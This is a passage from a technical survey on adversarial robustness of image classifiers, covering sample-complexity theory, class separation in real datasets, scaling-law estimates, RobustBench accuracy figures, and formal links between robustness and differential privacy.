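In Tsipras and colleagues' task, no accurate and robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task in which one does exist but is much harder to learn. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of zero. The noise is low enough that a single training example is sufficient for 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% accuracy against an attacker with budget r, a simple averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to

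$$r^2\sqrt{d}$$

unless r is very small. No training method can do much better. With fewer than about r²√d/log d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any method is close to 50%, the same as guessing.

The classifier needs the extra examples to make its weights more precise. If a developer uses one training example as the weights, the weights contain the true centre of the class plus that example's noise. An ordinary test input has its own random noise, and the two sets of noise mostly cancel. But an attacker can push every feature in whichever direction does the most harm, so the errors in the weights add up. Averaging more training examples reduces these errors.

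A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, the square root of which is about 55. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528, with a square root of about 388. These square roots only give a sense of scale, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and real images don't form two bell-shaped clouds.

The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy depends heavily on the kind of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each feature to the nearer value, which undoes any small change. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy, although classifiers that can't round still need many more for robustness. Most pixels in the MNIST digits are almost fully black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as robust against moderate attacks as the best defences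 of the time.

More data also doesn't always close the gap between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra examples can widen the gap in some cases. It also finds that more data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

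Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real image data. They measured how close any training image comes to an image from another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
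| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. An attacker can make two images from different classes identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, twice the budget is 0.062, well below 0.212.

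Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and against any attacker with a budget below r. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r can't bring it closer to another class than to its own. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the classes there overlap, and the limit for that task also requires a budget large enough to reverse the weak features, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic for image datasets.

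The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. Nobody has a list of all possible photographs of cats, and the nearest training image may be a poor guide to a new photograph. Schmidt and colleagues' result is about this difficulty, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem. Tsipras and colleagues point out that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose that accuracy when training removes those features.

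Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for much of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.5% on test images, so the network had learned patterns that didn't carry over to new photographs. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on house numbers, the easier dataset, where the most accurate robust network reached 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. It recovered much less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network was still more than seven points behind.

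### Unlabelled and generated images

The second term in TRADES doesn't contain the label, so a developer can compute it for unlabelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that with enough unlabelled images, learning to be robust can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. It also reports improved robust accuracy from this approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a related method, in which an ordinary model labels the new images and the robust model learns to give those labels to both the original and altered versions.

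Image generators can supply even more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 84.92% and 56.43% for the best TRADES network in 2019. Both accuracies rose, so the 2019 trade-off was partly due to too little data and computing power.

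As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. A modified version of the network scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 62.12% on ImageNet, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The attacker's budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies aren't comparable. The ImageNet model also uses the same modification as the CIFAR-10 network whose score fell, so its true robust accuracy may be a little lower than listed.

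#### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust models often leave out the accuracy of the same network without the defence. Bunzel collected this figure for 184 of the 186 robust models from RobustBench, using a similar network when there was no result for the same one. For exact matches, the robust models lost an average of 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gaps are much larger, at 12, 29 and 18 points, when the robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any design, but some of that difference is unrelated to robustness.

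Even the matched comparisons are imperfect, because the robust and ordinary networks often come from different research groups with different training methods. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) makes a more direct comparison by training three sizes of the same ImageNet network with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

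The best CIFAR-10 network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, seems to lose less accuracy. It reaches 93.68%, only about two points below the 95% to 96% of ordinary networks in the same family. But those networks didn't have the 300 million extra images it was trained on, which might have made them more accurate too.

### What more computing power would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out how much further larger models and datasets could go. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

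$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. With perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The estimate assumes that training methods don't improve.

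Some of the remaining errors are due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would have got all the others right. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed what their labels said. Without these, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. This comparison favours the people, because the attacker designed the images to fool the network.

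For about 280 of the 727 images, the network and most of the viewers chose the same wrong class. This weakens the argument from separation, because if a slightly altered photograph of a horse looks like another animal to most people, the two classes are closer together than the photographs in the dataset suggest.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They studied the set of all images a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varies substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while the dataset's photographs of a class vary substantially in only about 10. Since the network's "cat" set spreads through almost the whole space of images, any photograph is close to it. Across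 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between networks and people. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with a little random noise, and noise can vary in every direction. The correlation across networks is better evidence, but it doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

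### Formal links with differential privacy

The mathematics of differential privacy can also limit how much a prediction changes when someone alters the input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2019) develops this idea by treating an image as the dataset and a small change to the image as a changed example.

Suppose that a classifier adds random noise to an image before classifying it. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. If no allowed change to the image can raise the probability of any set of answers by more than a factor of e^ε plus δ, the most likely class stays the same as long as

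$$p_A \;>\; e^{2\epsilon}\,p_B+(1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

At worst, the change lowers the first probability by a factor of e^ε and raises the second by the same factor, apart from the small δ terms. If the probabilities are 90% and 10% and δ is zero, the prediction cannot change for any ε below about 1.1.

The amount of noise needed depends on the attack. With Laplace noise, ε equals the total change to the image divided by the noise scale. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96 times the full range from black to white. Keeping ε at 1 would require a noise scale just as large, which would destroy the image. Gaussian noise handles changes spread over many pixels much better, but the amount needed for this attack would still obscure most of the image.

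The same condition certifies predictions against changes to the training data if the randomness comes from private training instead of noisy classification. Changing k training examples multiplies ε by k. If 90% of private training runs give one answer and 10% give another, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the condition guarantees that the majority answer stays the same after ten changed examples, but not after eleven. Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificates against flipped labels use similar reasoning.

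#### From robust estimates to private ones

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, prove a different link, between privacy and resistance to corrupted training data. They give a general way to turn robust estimators into differentially private ones. For several standard problems, such as estimating the mean of high-dimensional data, the private estimators have the best possible trade-offs between accuracy, privacy and the amount of data. Some also run in a practical amount of time and tolerate nearly as many corrupted examples as any method could.

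Robust methods aren't automatically private. For example, the median income of 1,001 people stays within the range of the honest incomes even if someone falsifies 500 of the records. The median is therefore very robust, but it isn't private, because it is exactly one person's income. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out two general differences. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, whereas robustness guarantees depend on assumptions about the honest data. Privacy also has to protect ordinary records, while robust methods only need to limit the effect of outliers.

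A little randomness makes the median private. From a fixed list of possible answers, the researcher counts how many records would have to change for the median to equal each answer. The researcher then picks an answer at random, giving each one a weight of

$$e^{-\epsilon\,\cdot\,\text{count}/2}$$

Changing one record changes each count by at most 1, so it changes each weight, and their total, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of any answer therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. The result is accurate because the median is robust. Moving the median above everyone's current income would take 501 changed records, so with ε = 1 an answer that high has a weight of about e⁻²⁵⁰.

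Privacy also gives some robustness, because it limits how much damage poisoned data can do, as Ma and colleagues showed. But a private method must be very reliable before any records are changed, because the highest possible chance of a badly wrong answer grows exponentially with the number of changed records.

These conversions are hard to apply to neural networks. Finding how many training examples must change to reverse a network's prediction could require retraining it on an enormous number of possible datasets. The theorems also concern only changes to the training data, so they don't imply that a private model resists altered test inputs.

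### Where the parallel fails

The two kinds of protection discard different information. A model has to ignore fragile features to resist altered inputs, even though those features may appear in every training example. Resisting changes to the training data instead requires limiting what the model learns from any single example, which, by the long-tail argument, mostly harms accuracy on rare cases.

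In Tsipras and colleagues' task, a model can depend little on any one training example and still fail when an attacker alters its inputs. With a million training examples, removing one hardly affects the average of the weak features, so private training could probably learn the 99% accurate classifier with little loss of accuracy. An attacker could still make that classifier mislabel at least 81% of inputs.

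For rare groups, a model can resist altered inputs while depending entirely on one example, if it gives that example's label to the whole area around it. Standard adversarial training seems to push models in this direction, as it roughly doubled the share of unstable predictions on most of Black and Fredrikson's datasets.

More data also affects the two losses differently. If every group in a population eventually has many examples, a model no longer needs to rely on lone ones, and the accuracy lost by limiting their influence shrinks towards zero. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the accuracy lost by making a model robust to altered inputs remains no matter how much data there is.

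Unlabelled images are more useful for altered inputs than for rare groups, because a developer can train a model to give the same answer for an image and its altered version without knowing the right answer. For a rare group, the model often lacks the label it needs. If a hospital has one labelled scan of a rare disease, a thousand unlabelled scans of it may help the model group them together, but the diagnosis for all of them still depends on the one label.

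Generated images have a similar weakness. If a generator learned from only one scan of the disease, training a model on variations of that scan might make it more robust to small changes in its inputs, but its predictions would still depend on one patient's record.
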